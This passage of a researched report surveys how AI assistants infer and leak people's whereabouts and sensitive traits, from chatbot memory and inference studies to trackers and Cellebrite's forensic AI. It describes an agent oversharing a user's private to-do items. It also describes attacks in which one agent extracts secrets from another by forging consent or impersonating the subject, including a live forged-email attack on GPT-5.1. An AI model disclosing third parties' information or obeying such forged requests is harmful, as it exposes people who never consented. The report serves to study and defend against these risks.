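About 28% of the entries contained personal data as defined by the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. About 7% contained data from the law's most sensitive categories, mainly health. GPT-4o classified the entries and agreed with human annotators 74% of the time, so these percentages are approximate. The GDPR counts location as personal data, but Dash and colleagues discuss only names, health, and economic, social and cultural identity. Their discussion gives no rate for home addresses, cities or travel plans.

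Under OpenAI's rules, as the paper describes them, ChatGPT should save facts that will be useful in future conversations and leave out short-lived ones. It should also leave out sensitive information unless the user asks. So it could save the city where Maya lives but should not save that Lena is at her mother's until Sunday.

However, ChatGPT does not reliably follow these rules. It had saved health information about 35% of the participants. One entry recorded that a user was preparing for a job interview, which is only temporarily true. If Lena asked for help with her interview in Richmond, a similar entry could remain after her plans changed.

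GPT-4o was also used to compare the entries with what people had written. It classified 77% as restating or summarising the user's words, 14% as logical inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some of the last group may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o did not have. Others claimed more than the user had said. For example, a request for bands like Nirvana became a note that the user likes Nirvana. A request for restaurants in Whitby could also become a note that the user lives there.

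Saved notes would make a jealous partner's search quicker, because a page of short statements takes a minute to read. ChatGPT users can review and delete their saved notes. But if Maya's assistant saved a note about Lena, only Maya could delete it.

### Which clues people notice and remove

People could avoid revealing their location if they knew which details to leave out. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested this with 240 US adults. Participants each read four short invented comments and, for each one, judged which of eight facts about the writer a language model could infer. They then learned the answer and tried to rewrite the comment to prevent that inference.

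Participants recognised location more often than any other fact. When a comment revealed where the writer lived, 67% of participants recognised this, compared with 21% for occupation. Random answers would have been right 40% of the time. Participants may have done better on location partly because they were generally inclined to suspect it. They also tended to choose it when the comment revealed only where the writer was born.

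Removing the clue was harder, and only 28% of all the rewrites stopped a model from inferring the fact. ChatGPT, given the same task and a simple instruction, succeeded 50% of the time. Rescriber, a tool that detects personal information in text, succeeded 24% of the time when it replaced words with placeholders and 12% when it substituted vaguer words. Both Rescriber rates cover only the comments in which it found something to change.

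One comment was about the ghost of an executed monarch in the Residenz, a palace in Munich. ChatGPT replaced the name with "a famous palace" but kept the monarch and the ornate halls, and a model could still work out the city. A participant called the palace a "local ghost story spot", described the monarch only as a man and dropped the word "ornate", which was enough to hide the city. The name was only one of several clues, as in Daniel's messages, where Lena's stitches connect her to "Bean".

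Wang and colleagues analyzed 124 of the rewrites. Participants had paraphrased in 60% of them, but this blocked the inference only 37% of the time, because the new wording often contained the same clue. Leaving out details worked in 63% of cases and making them more general worked in 67%. Deliberate ambiguity worked in 71%, but that is only 10 of 14 cases. The researchers had picked roughly equal numbers of successful and failed rewrites, so these rates can be used to compare strategies but overstate how often each would succeed.

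Dash and colleagues built a tool that rewrites questions before they reach ChatGPT. For example, it turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a general question about strategies for quitting. In a test on about 36 questions, GPT-4o judged that at least 94% of the rewritten versions revealed less about the user. This works because a chatbot can often give useful advice without knowing whom it is for. It would not have helped Daniel, because his message to his sister contained nothing except where Lena was.

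### How people react to inferences about themselves

Radway and colleagues asked PRIVA-SEE's participants, before and after they saw the inferences, how comfortable they would be giving a social media app access to their data. Their comfort fell for photos, calendars, location and contacts. It fell most for photos and least for contacts, which people had been reluctant to share from the start.

For location, the researchers' statistical model estimates that the odds of choosing a higher comfort rating roughly halved for a participant with average reactions to the inferences (a change of −0.731 in the log odds, which multiplies the odds by 0.48). Someone with an even chance of answering "somewhat comfortable" or better beforehand would have had about a 32% chance afterwards.

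At the end, 52% said they would change how they grant permissions and 28% said they would not, in some cases because they were already careful. Thirteen people said they had become more comfortable. Participants gave these answers within minutes of seeing the inferences, in a study that was clearly about privacy and had no comparison group. The answers are evidence of what people intended to do, but the researchers did not check whether they later did so. The researchers also use the results to argue for clearer permission requests and stricter rules on how people may use AI models.

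In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a model could infer from their own histories. Each person rated about 12 inferences. They chose half themselves, and the system picked the other half as especially sensitive. Their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, and they reported more curiosity than distress, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

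Discomfort depended partly on surprise. Comfort ratings averaged 3.17 for inferences that people found intrusive but had expected, and 1.74 for those they found both intrusive and surprising. People may therefore find inferences from messages harder to accept than GPS tracking. Most people know that a phone can track their location, but they may not expect a remark about stitches to help reveal where someone is staying.

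Both studies found that people were often more comfortable when an inference was correct. PRIVA-SEE's participants were at least somewhat comfortable with 66% of the accurate inferences and 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones. Some worried about the consequences of a mistake. One participant, whose income the models had overestimated, did not want a burglar to make the same error. In the ChatGPT study, however, 15 of the 215 inferences were accurate and still made people uncomfortable, including one about legal records that touched on gender identity.

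Comfort with an inference varied widely by recipient. Monteiro and colleagues found an average comfort of 3.75 with ChatGPT's provider using an inference to improve conversations, 2.58 with advertisers using it and 2.34 with outside tools using it to act on the person's behalf. Contextual integrity would predict such a difference. However, the survey paired each recipient with a different purpose, so the effects of recipient and purpose cannot be separated. The questions did not cover partners, employers or the police.

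The study's six categories did not include location. The closest category was relationships, which people were least willing to share. Their comfort with sharing this information averaged 3.11 for the provider and just over 2 for the other two recipients. An inference such as "Lena is staying with her mother" would reveal both a relationship and a place.

Some errors arose because someone else had written part of a participant's history. One participant shared an account, and the system drew inferences from what the other user had typed. Another had pasted in a job description, and the system treated one of its details as a fact about them. People also paste in friends' messages when they want help with a reply. If Priya pasted in Maya's message "I'm at mum's all week", an assistant could conclude that Priya was staying with her mother.

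Participants wanted to correct wrong inferences, restrict who could use accurate ones and have some inferences expire. Expiry would suit inferences about whereabouts particularly well, since most are out of date within days. But the 18 participants were judging inferences about themselves, and because they know AI well, they may be less worried about such inferences than most people. The friends and relatives who appeared in the data were not asked in either study what they would accept.

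### No study yet of third parties in real messages

No published study appears to have measured how accurately a model can locate a third party from real messages between people. GroupAssistBench comes closest, but its questions about Chinese group chats covered facts of every kind, not just location. PRIVA-SEE made inferences about participants' relatives without using their messages. Zaman and Garimella used messages sent to ChatGPT and tested inferences about the people who wrote them.

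Consent is one likely reason for the gap. A volunteer can donate their own side of a conversation with a chatbot, but Daniel's chats also contain messages from Maya, Priya and Tom, and a good deal about Lena, who is not in the group and might object if asked. Removing everything about people who had not agreed would also remove what the researchers wanted to study.

The researchers would also need to know where each person really was. Daniel believed that Lena would stay in Whitby until Sunday, but he could not say for certain when she left. The researchers would therefore have to ask Lena herself, or use her phone's location history if she agreed to share it. PRIVA-SEE asked only the people who donated the messages about its inferences, which would not be enough here.

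Researchers could recruit a whole circle of friends, including those outside a particular chat, and collect messages they had already written, since people may write differently if they know that researchers will read them. They could then check a model's inferences against the location histories on the friends' phones. They could report separately how often the model names the right person, place and day, and how often it answers confidently when the messages do not contain the answer. Friends who all agree to take part may be more open with one another than most, so the study would not establish how well a model could locate someone who was trying to hide her whereabouts.

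## Tests of assistants that can read a user's messages

An assistant that answers messages for its user can reveal where someone is without being asked. Suppose a colleague emails Maya to move Thursday's call. Her assistant, which can read her calendar and messages, replies, "Maya is driving back from her mum's on Thursday, so Friday would suit her better." The colleague only wanted a time, but now knows that Maya is away from home until Thursday.

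Some consumer assistants, including Siri AI and Gemini, already have access to users' messages. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's and Meta's descriptions of their assistants, which learn about a user from earlier conversations and connected apps. An assistant like this has to decide what to leave out of each reply.

*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) studies AI agents that operate apps by clicking and typing. In one case, the user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to check a to-do list and send "the remaining" to Nora, a manager who wanted a status update. The agent sent her all 12 unfinished items, including a medical check-up, a vet's appointment and a reminder to send a portfolio to someone at Stripe, which might suggest that the user was looking for another job. It would also have sent an item that mentioned a place, such as "take Lena's post to Whitby", if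 the list had included one. This was a single run and the request was ambiguous, but most people would have known which items Nora meant.

### Clues in an ordinary reply

The to-do list stated everything outright, but Huang and colleagues tested five current models for *inferential leakage*, which is disclosure through clues that let the reader guess a fact the text never states. They invented ten people and gave each a memory of 27 short statements about matters such as work, hobbies and shopping. To each memory they added three records that pointed to one sensitive fact, such as a tax record listing insulin supplies. The ten facts were six health conditions, two religions and two financial circumstances.

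Each model had to answer ten routine requests about hotels, travel, meals or a work meeting. Excluding impossible combinations, such as a pregnant man, left 950 cases. In one, a coordinator asks Paula, who has type 1 diabetes, to confirm her dates for a conference and mention anything the hotel should know. GPT-6.1 Sol's reply asked for a refrigerator "suitable for storing insulin", though it could have asked for one without giving the reason.

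The researchers then gave each reply to another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which played the recipient and made at most three guesses about the writer's private characteristics. This simulated recipient did not ask leading questions or try to trick the assistant. Its first guess about Paula was that she had diabetes.

A recipient might also guess correctly by luck, or from something else in the person's memory. Huang and colleagues therefore repeated every request without the three sensitive records and subtracted the share of correct guesses in these control runs. In Paula's control runs, the recipient guessed only that she was vegetarian. The researchers also excluded cases where the assistant had to mention the sensitive fact to complete the task.

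The researchers tried two prompts. The ordinary prompt asked for a personalised reply, and the privacy prompt also told the model not to overshare and to include only the details the recipient needed.

| Model | Stated outright, ordinary prompt | Inferred, ordinary prompt | Stated outright, privacy prompt | Inferred, privacy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 40.8% | 0.0% | 25.2% |
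| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 26.1% | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 55.7% | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 61.3% | 14.7% | 37.4% |

With the privacy prompt, three of the models stated the sensitive fact in fewer than 1% of cases, but the recipient could still infer it in 16% to 25%. The prompt hardly affected how useful the replies were, and they still met all of the user's practical requirements at least 90% of the time.

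The two kinds of leak overlap, because a recipient can also guess a fact that the reply states. Most of Muse Spark's 61.3% under the ordinary prompt probably comes from such statements. The line between the two depends on a list of words. The list included "diabetes" but not "insulin", so Paula's reply counted as a clue, as did replies saying that someone keeps kosher. Many people would say that these replies disclosed the fact.

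The rates are also higher than a user should expect for a single message, because the researchers generated five replies to each request and counted a leak if any of them gave the fact away. They also told the simulated recipient to act as an "adversarial inference agent", and a real hotel coordinator would seldom read a booking email that closely. When only the recipient's first guess counted, the rates for the three best models under the privacy prompt were 13% to 21%.

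Two further experiments with GPT-6.1 Sol suggest that the problem is hard to remove. Under the ordinary prompt, letting the model reason for longer cut outright statements of the sensitive fact from 18.1% to 4.9%, but the recipient's first guess was still right in 35.4% of cases, down from 42.2%. Under the privacy prompt, deleting the name of the sensitive fact from the records lowered the rate of correct first guesses only from 21.0% to 20.6%. The model could infer what the person needed from a list of medical supplies, and its replies contained the same clues.

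### How a reply could reveal a place

InferPriv covered health, religion and finances, but not location. A reply could reveal someone's location in the same way. Suppose a friend emails a dozen people, including Lena's former partner and Maya, to arrange a birthday dinner, and asks whether Lena can come. Maya's assistant replies to everyone: "I'll be there! Lena can't do Saturday because the last train back from the coast is too early, but she's home from Monday."

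The reply doesn't name Whitby or Lena's mother, but Lena's former partner knows where her mother lives, so he can still work out where Lena is and how long she will be there. "Lena can't do Saturday" would have answered the question.

It is hard to say how often this would happen. The simulated recipient had only general knowledge, while a former partner could infer much more from a small clue. A person's location is also relevant to scheduling requests more often than diabetes is, so an assistant has more reason to mention it. Huang and colleagues measured only what a reply revealed about the user. They told the recipient to distinguish the user from relatives and other people, so a leak about someone like Lena would not have counted.

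### Whether assistants recognise other people's information

To protect Lena, Maya's assistant would first have to recognise that a message in Maya's account also concerns Lena. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on this with 97 invented scenarios involving material such as group chats, calendars and shared location data. Six models recognised more than 90% of the time that the information concerned several people. But seven scored below 74% at identifying the other people affected, and five scored below 77% at judging whether sharing the information was appropriate.

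These scores are difficult to interpret because two of the questions had the same correct answer every time. The information always concerned several people and sharing it was always inappropriate, so a model that always gave those answers would have got full marks on both. All eight models were open models from 2024, and newer ones may do better. However, Hussain and colleagues cite earlier research that found a model's answers to privacy questions do not reliably predict what it does when carrying out a task.

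A group chat makes the decision harder, because everyone in the group sees the assistant's answer. Daniel may know which town Lena's mother lives in, but Tom may not. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) found that tests of one-to-one conversations underestimate how much assistants leak in groups. Existing defences only partly reduced the leaks and made the assistants less useful.

*PiSAs* (Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested systems that serve several users at once and found none with acceptable privacy, even though nobody was trying to extract information. Dividing up the information or changing how the system remembered it moved the leaks elsewhere without stopping them. The tests used artificial data and gave the system one task at a time, so they could not detect whether information it had properly read for one task leaked during another.

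Tests also tend to examine one part of an assistant at a time, such as its memory or its messages to other agents. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, found this in every benchmark it covered. Such tests therefore reveal little about facts that an assistant pieces together from a calendar entry, an old message and a saved note.

### How much research covers people in Lena's position

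In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on how assistants built for one person affect other people. They found 58 studies published up to September 2026, which described 118 distinct risks.

Most of this research is about people who deal with the assistant directly. The review recorded 123 instances in which another person was involved. In 100, that person shared the assistant or exchanged messages with or through it. In another 15, they were near its microphone or camera, or were exposed to what it said or did. Only eight concerned people who appear in a user's messages, calendar or documents. *Your Permission Leaks My Data* (Kim and Lee, 2026), one of the studies behind those eight, found that agents could combine traces from such sources to infer sensitive information about people connected to the user.

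Researchers had built or tested responses to 32 of the 118 risks (27.1%) and had only proposed responses to another 70. The review found no response to the remaining 16. These counts reflect what researchers have chosen to study and are weak evidence of how common each risk is. A tested response may also work badly.

The review also covers people who share a chatbot account with family, friends or strangers to save money. Some read one another's histories, and could later use a person's private questions about a disagreement against them. Others deleted their histories or moved to a private account. Someone planning to leave a partner could reveal her new town by asking a shared assistant about flats there.

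### When another agent tries to extract the information

*Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation* (Zhang and Yang, 2025) describes simulations in which an agent tries to obtain the sensitive information, unlike the tests described so far. Each simulation had three agents. The first represented the subject and shared something sensitive with the second. The third then tried to get it from the second over several rounds of messages. Lena would be in a similar situation if she told Daniel where she was staying and somebody else's agent messaged Daniel's agent to find out.

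Zhang and Yang ran 100 scenarios ten times each, using imitation versions of Gmail, Facebook, Messenger and Notion. One agent held sensitive information and had instructions to maintain the highest privacy standards, while an attacking agent had only basic instructions to obtain that information. Among the five other models tested as defenders against GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 leaked something sensitive least often (19.2% of runs) and GPT-4.1 nano most often (42.4%).

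The researchers then had a model study the transcripts and alternately rewrite the attacker's and the defender's instructions, starting with the attacker's. They did this on five scenarios where very little had leaked at first. Their score combines how much leaked with how quickly, from 0% if nothing leaked to 100% if everything leaked in the defender's first action.

The score rose from 3.4% to 76.0% when the attacker falsely claimed that the subject had agreed. It fell to 2.5% when the defender had to confirm this with the subject, then rose to 42.2% when the attacker posed as the subject. The final defence, which required the defender to check who was writing at every step, lowered it to 7.1%. Across the 100 original scenarios, the score was 4.9% with that defence against the strongest attacks, compared with 31.2% with the basic instructions against plain requests.

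The final defence also let the agent contact the subject if it needed to. That would matter a good deal to Lena, because she would find out that someone was asking about her.

The models in the simulation are now old, and the stronger ones defended better. Replacing GPT-4.1 mini with GPT-4.1 as the defender roughly halved the score, from 31.2% to 16.5%, while making the same change to the attacker raised it only to 33.0%. Zhang and Yang also tested a newer model, GPT-5.1, outside the simulation. They had it handle a live Outlook account through OpenAI's Atlas browser and tried to get a person's mental-health diagnosis from it. They succeeded in three of five attempts, and in the other two the model treated the message as suspicious. Five attempts are too few to estimate a rate, and the trial did not involve location, but it shows that a current email account did not reliably protect the agent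 against a forged message.

### Trackers on chatbot websites

A user who pastes a friend's message into a chatbot may also send part of it to an advertising company. Many websites contain trackers, scripts from companies such as Google and Meta that record what visitors do so the site's owner can measure traffic and advertising.

In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (forthcoming, 2027) examined 42 chatbot websites in May 2026, 25 of them general and 17 specialised in education, health or law. They asked most of the general chatbots about the weather in a particular city and for a dentist in one of its neighbourhoods. The researchers found that 21 of the 42 sites sent conversation titles to outside trackers, and nine sent the user's exact words.

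The titles leak because trackers routinely collect page titles, such as "Men's Running Shoes" on a shop's website. A chatbot typically gives each conversation its own page and generates a title from what the user wrote, so the tracker receives a summary of a private question. Of the nine general sites examined more closely, all sent the title or prompt to a tracker when the user went back to an earlier conversation, and six had already done so when the user submitted the prompt.

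On 15 of the 21 sites, one company received both information about the conversation and the user's email address, which was sometimes scrambled. The researchers could not always confirm that the company could connect the two. ChatGPT and Grok were among the 21 but have since removed the trackers, and a legal chatbot called TheLawGPT fixed the problem after the researchers reported it.

In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) asked 20 popular chatbots a single question, "pregnancy test near me". Seventeen shared some information with outside companies, though often only the web address or identifying number of the conversation. Three sent readable parts of both the question and the answer to Microsoft Clarity, a service that lets site owners replay what visitors saw on their screens. One of the three, Genspark, also sent the whole question to Google Maps to display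 a map.

Seven of the 20 sites offered a private or temporary chat. Jazlan and colleagues found no conversation text or user identity going to outside companies in that mode, although the sites' descriptions of it mostly discuss storage and training rather than tracking.

Neither audit tested pasted messages, but the same mechanism would apply to them. If Maya pasted in Daniel's message and asked for help with a reply, the site might title the conversation "Lena's stay in Whitby" and send that title to an advertising company along with Maya's email address. Both audits covered only websites, so they do not show whether assistants built into phones, which can read messages without anyone pasting them, share information this way.

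## Police phone analysis and reported cases of misuse

If police seized Tom's phone in an investigation unrelated to Lena, they would get everything on it, including the group chat about her. In the past, an officer would have had to read the chat to learn anything from it. Cellebrite, an Israeli company whose software police around the world use to break into phones and copy their contents, now sells AI tools that do much of this reading.

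### What Cellebrite's tools are for

Investigators used to send a phone to a laboratory, where an expert picked out the data covered by a search warrant and sent it back, according to Computer Weekly's *AI tools offer ‘near-real-time’ analysis of data from seized mobile phones*. With Guardian Investigate, which Cellebrite launched in March 2026, they can search the data themselves as soon as it is uploaded to a cloud service. Cellebrite (2026) says investigators can ask questions about their evidence, find links and build timelines across files. Guardian, the company's system for storing and sharing evidence, can also summarise long chats and translate messages into English, according to Cellebrite's list of features.

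Cellebrite's Guardian Investigate maps people's movements by combining a phone's contents with call detail records, a phone network's logs of calls. The company's *Guardian Investigate* (2026) presents this as a way to see relationships and location patterns.

Genesis is a separate product with a chat window like ChatGPT's, for organisations that want to keep their data in-house. Cellebrite put it on general sale to state and local governments in North America in June 2026 (Cellebrite, 2026). Genesis accepts more than 35 types of evidence, including messages and call records, and maps people's movements and events during a case. Investigators can set it to search only what their warrant allows. The autumn release added further analysis of call records and drone data (Forensic Focus, *DFIR News, 27 Oct 2026*, 2026).

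Developers normally have to program forensic software to read each app's data format. Forensic Focus' *Agentic AI For Digital Investigations* (2026) notes that Genesis can decode raw databases, and in August Cellebrite (2026) added a feature for new apps and little-known chat platforms. Friends who move their conversation to an obscure app would therefore get less protection from its obscurity than before.

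### What a reporter saw and what customers claim

Computer Weekly describes two demonstrations. In one, Guardian Investigate tracked a person's movements over time using Google Maps data and records of the masts a phone had connected to. In the other, Matt Goeckel, a former law enforcement official who now works for Cellebrite, had the software identify a phone's owner. It took the email addresses used to log in to the phone's apps and searched the public internet for the person behind them. Goeckel said such a search can find photos, other names, phone numbers and home addresses.

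Cellebrite ran both demonstrations, and the article gives no error rate for either. The movement map came from mast records, so it doesn't show that the software can work out where "her mum's" is. Identifying the owner is closer to the re-identification experiments, but it's easier because an email address is a much better clue than a writer's job or hobbies.

The article also describes some features that the reporter does not claim to have seen working. One flags unusual behaviour, such as two people who often talk suddenly stopping, or someone switching a phone to airplane mode. Either could be a sign of a crime, but could also have an innocent explanation, such as a falling-out between friends or a flight.

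The best-known claim about chats comes from the Brazoria County Sheriff's Office in Texas, which piloted Guardian Investigate. In a testimonial for Cellebrite, the office said the software had summarised a device holding 200,000 text messages in a fraction of the time people would need, and had "instantly" revealed connections that would have been nearly impossible to find by hand.

The claim about speed is plausible, since a person spending five seconds on each message would need 278 hours, or about seven working weeks, to read 200,000 messages. But Computer Weekly's account of the testimonial does not include how many of the connections were real or what the summary left out. The office is also not neutral, since its digital forensics investigator, Kent Nielsen, belongs to a Cellebrite programme for customers who help develop its products.

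Other customers report similar time savings. A sheriff's office in Louisiana said that Genesis found 16 previously unidentified victims on three suspects' devices within 15 minutes, and estimated that doing this by hand would have taken two weeks. Cellebrite says that Genesis found evidence of a planned terrorist attack in Australia in three minutes, compared with two to three weeks for an analyst. In most of these accounts, the time for manual analysis is an estimate, because nobody did the work by hand. The times given for the software also leave out the time people spent checking its answers.

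### The investigators' case

Police have far more data than they can read. A standard phone holds around 60,000 messages, 32,000 images and 1,000 videos, according to a presentation on Cellebrite's tools reported in GovNet's *Digital Forensics and Fraud Investigation*. Reviewing the evidence on one device and writing it up took an average of 39 hours. Nielsen's laboratory in Texas has three staff and processes about 215 devices a year, according to Cellebrite's *Brazoria County Sheriff’s Office*. At 39 hours each, those devices would take 8,385 hours, more than four people could work in a year.

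Delay can also do harm, because a child may still be with an abuser while an officer works through a phone, and police can hold a suspect only for a limited time. Officers may also be unable to read the language the messages are written in. A detective in Pennsylvania told Cellebrite that its software had translated and summarised chats between suspects, which helped link a series of parcel thefts to an international crime ring.

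Investigators could also argue that a focused search is less intrusive than having an officer read everything. If Genesis searched Tom's phone only for messages about a burglary, an officer might never see the ones about Lena's stitches. But how intrusive the search is depends on what investigators ask for, and they could just as easily ask for a list of everyone Tom knows and where each person lives.

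### Objections from Granick and Sommer

In 404 Media's article *Cellebrite Is Using AI to Summarize Chat Logs and Audio*, Jennifer Granick, a surveillance lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), objected to AI summaries of chats. "Often you cannot trace back where a conclusion came from," she wrote, adding that AI systems hallucinate. She also warned that a model trained only on cases that ended in convictions would never learn to recognise a case that should not go to court.

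Cellebrite's current descriptions of Genesis address part of this. The company says that answers cite the underlying evidence, that the system logs every query with the user's name and the time, and that it does not train models on customers' data. The last statement rules out customers' data but doesn't identify the training data the company did use, so Granick's concern about convictions remains unresolved.

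Peter Sommer, a forensic expert who knows Cellebrite's technology, accepts that AI is good at sorting through large amounts of data. He told Computer Weekly that investigators must then check the results by hand against the original data if the evidence is to stand up in court. Some customers agree. Nielsen said investigators should not depend on AI "100 percent", and a laboratory director in New Jersey said his team still validates everything Genesis produces.

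Checking citations would catch an invented message, but not every mistake. If Genesis reported that Lena was in London on 10 July and cited Tom's message about the District line, an officer would find that the message was real and correctly dated. The officer would have to read the rest of the chat to see that Tom might have meant his sister.

Checking the software's findings also does not reveal what it missed. In one of Cellebrite's examples, a small sheriff's department received a new tip about a missing person and used Genesis to search all its records. The investigators "immediately" concluded that the tip was irrelevant, which saved weeks of work. If the search had overlooked the only message that supported the tip, they would have had no citation to check and no reason to look further.

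### Reading messages from companies

Cellebrite's announcements contain no error rates, so the best evidence on reliability comes from academic studies of other systems. There are still few such studies. Studiawan, Breitinger and Scanlon write in *Towards a standardized methodology and dataset* that the field has relied largely on case studies and examples and lacks a standard way to measure performance.

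Messages that companies send automatically are the easiest to analyse. A taxi receipt, for example, usually gives the start, destination and time of the ride. *Your forensic AI-assistant, SERENA* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that uses GPT-4o to separate such messages from personal ones, then extracts up to nine details from each, including addresses and times. The tool highlights these details in the original message so that an investigator can check them.

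On 50 real messages, precision and recall were at least 98% for every type of message, from bookings to payment receipts. In one of its few mistakes, the model treated "800-USA-RAIL", a phone number spelled partly in letters, as an ordinary number. The model was slightly less accurate at sorting messages. When the researchers rewrote 25 automated messages in a chatty style, with emojis and misspellings, the model still classified four of them as automated, giving a precision of 86.2%.

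The high scores therefore apply only to tidy text with explicit facts, and the tool excludes personal messages. Automated messages could still supply details that friends leave out. For example, a train ticket on Lena's own phone might show which day she had planned to leave Whitby.

### Keeping the messages around a keyword

Personal chats are harder because people use slang and code words. Mobile Evidence Contextual Analysis (MECA) is a method for judging whether such chats concern a crime. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Forensics in the Age of Large Language Models*, describe how it works:

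- Forensic software copies the messages from a seized phone, and another program masks names, phone numbers and email addresses.
- A keyword search, for a term such as "drugs", finds messages that may be relevant.
- The system keeps each matching message together with about 40 lines before it and 40 after it from the same chat.
- GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 each read the extract, with every message labelled by speaker, and decide whether it is relevant to the case.

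The instructions appear both before and after the extract, because some models, particularly Gemini, tended to forget them while reading a long conversation.

A single message can be misleading without the lines around it. "This cake is like a drug" contains a keyword, but the rest of the conversation would show that it is about cake. Forensic Focus' *Digital Forensics Round-Up, July 09 2025* (2025) describes a test of the same three models on more than 140,000 real messages from Korean drug cases, so it appears to be summarising the same study. It reports that the models could effectively tell criminal conversations from figurative language. Neither account gives an accuracy figure, so it's not clear how often the models were wrong.

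Someone tracing Lena who read 40 lines on each side of a keyword match would see the whole July conversation in the group chat, but not Daniel's message about the flat in Whitby, which he sent in a different chat four months earlier. A keyword search also finds nothing when people avoid the keyword, as they might when talking in code.

Yin and colleagues describe another method, in which GPT-4 Turbo turns phone data into a network of people, addresses and phone numbers, joined by labelled lines such as "lives-in" between a person and an address. Investigators can then see connections that are scattered across many messages. The method partly assumes that items close together in the text are related, which could easily cause errors in a group chat. For example, Tom's message about his sister's interview comes straight after Daniel's about Lena's, so a program that relied on distance might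 connect Hana with Richmond.

### A staged phone with known answers

*Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model* (Khatiwala, Addai and Xu, 2026) tested GPT-4 on a Samsung phone whose contents were already well understood. Two of Cellebrite's forensics competitions had used the phone, with a staged story about car theft. The researchers converted its databases into plain rows of text, gave each row an identifier that led back to its source, and had the model process 2,000 rows. The model extracted details such as names, times and searches, and scored its own confidence in each.

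Of the 42 items it found, 40 were correct. After merging duplicates, the researchers drew 72 links between items, such as a time and the app in use at that time, and 68 of these were correct. Two of the four errors were among the 24 links between times and apps, and the other two were among only five links between email addresses and apps.

The system made the wrong links because it lacked information about where an item belonged. In one case, it connected an email address to Twitter because the two appeared together, although no log showed a connection. A similar mistake with messages would be to assume that Maya was in York because she and the quiz appear in the same conversation.

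Khatiwala and colleagues report that the model found 100% of the relevant evidence, but they calculated this figure by assuming that it had missed nothing. They also had the model look for addresses and coordinates, but none of the 72 links they checked was about a place, so the study provides little evidence of how well a model can map someone's movements.

One example in the paper shows why it matters to check a model's output against the original text. The model's tasks included repairing damaged text, and its cleaned version of an email address has two fewer letters than the raw record, yet has the maximum confidence score of 10. Another part of the paper gives the longer spelling, so the researchers may have mistyped the shorter one. If a model made a similar change to a house number, it could send police to a neighbour's home.

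### Reports with unsupported claims

Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test in *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting*, breaking complete reports into single claims and checking each one. They gave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 235B evidence from two Android phones, and told the models to use only that evidence, cite it and avoid unsupported interpretation. The six reports contained 612 claims, of which 17 had no factual content.

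Of the remaining 595 claims, the evidence supported 424, or 71%. It did not support 163 and contradicted four, together 28%. The other four were overstated or incomplete. An unsupported claim may still be true. For example, the claim that Lena drove to York would be unsupported if the evidence showed only that she had been there, even if she had in fact driven.

The overall figure combines two different tests. The first phone came from a public collection of forensic data, and the reports on it were limited to facts about Google Voice, a calling and messaging service. All three models included all 27 facts that a report should have contained, but 23% of their claims were unsupported or contradicted. The second test was designed to catch models making unsupported claims. The researchers had decided that none of the phone's 65 records justified a finding, so a good report would have contained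 very little. The models still made 48 factual claims, 39 of which were unsupported or contradicted.

Citations were unreliable too, and differed greatly between models in the test on the first phone.

| Model | Valid citations | Citations required | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 168 | 189 | 89% |
| Qwen3 235B | 145 | 189 | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 135 | 0% |

Llama found every required fact but cited none of them correctly. Some of the invalid citations could have been in the wrong form, and others could have referred to evidence that did not exist, so the citation score of zero does not mean that Llama made them all up. Either way, an officer who tried to follow Sommer's advice would have had to search for the sources himself.

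These results do not show how often Genesis makes mistakes, because Das and colleagues tested only one report per model for each phone, and two of the models were small or inexpensive. Even so, the study gives good reason to think that telling a model to rely only on the evidence does not ensure that it will. It also suggests that checking is hard for people, since the researchers judged the claims twice and their judgements differed on 118 of the 612 claims.

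Das and colleagues add that files and timestamps alone do not prove who used a phone or what that person did. If Lena had left her phone at the Lantern, its records would place her there all night.

### Cases in which software helped to find someone

Some of the clearest reports of AI helping to find a person come from Cellebrite's customers. In one, police had arrested a student who threatened to carry out a school shooting. Investigators used Genesis, Cellebrite's AI tool, to analyze data from his phone and, within five prompts, identified a second student across the country who was planning a similar attack. Cellebrite does not say whether the decisive clue was in a message or whether the software inferred the second student's location.

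In another case, a police agency used Genesis on three months of phone calls by five prisoners, and it picked out three minutes about the location of illegal guns. Police seized more than 200 guns and arrested three people. This is close to inferring location from private conversation, but it located guns rather than a person, and the callers may have named the place outright.

Most people would approve of both uses. They also show that a phone search can reach people other than the owner, since the second student had not been arrested and the 16 victims in Louisiana were not suspects. The same questions would work on the contacts of a journalist or a protester.

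A documented case of that kind of misuse comes from Russia, although it involves phone extraction and not a language model. Citizen Lab's *Russia Breaks Into Human Rights Activist’s Phone With Cellebrite* describes how the authorities used Cellebrite's technology on the phone of the activist Pivovarov. Hackers known as COLDRIVER later targeted people in his social circle, including a government opponent living abroad. Citizen Lab says that information from the phone may have helped to select these targets, but that the link needs further investigation. The authorities also seized his MacBook, but its encryption appears to have kept them out.

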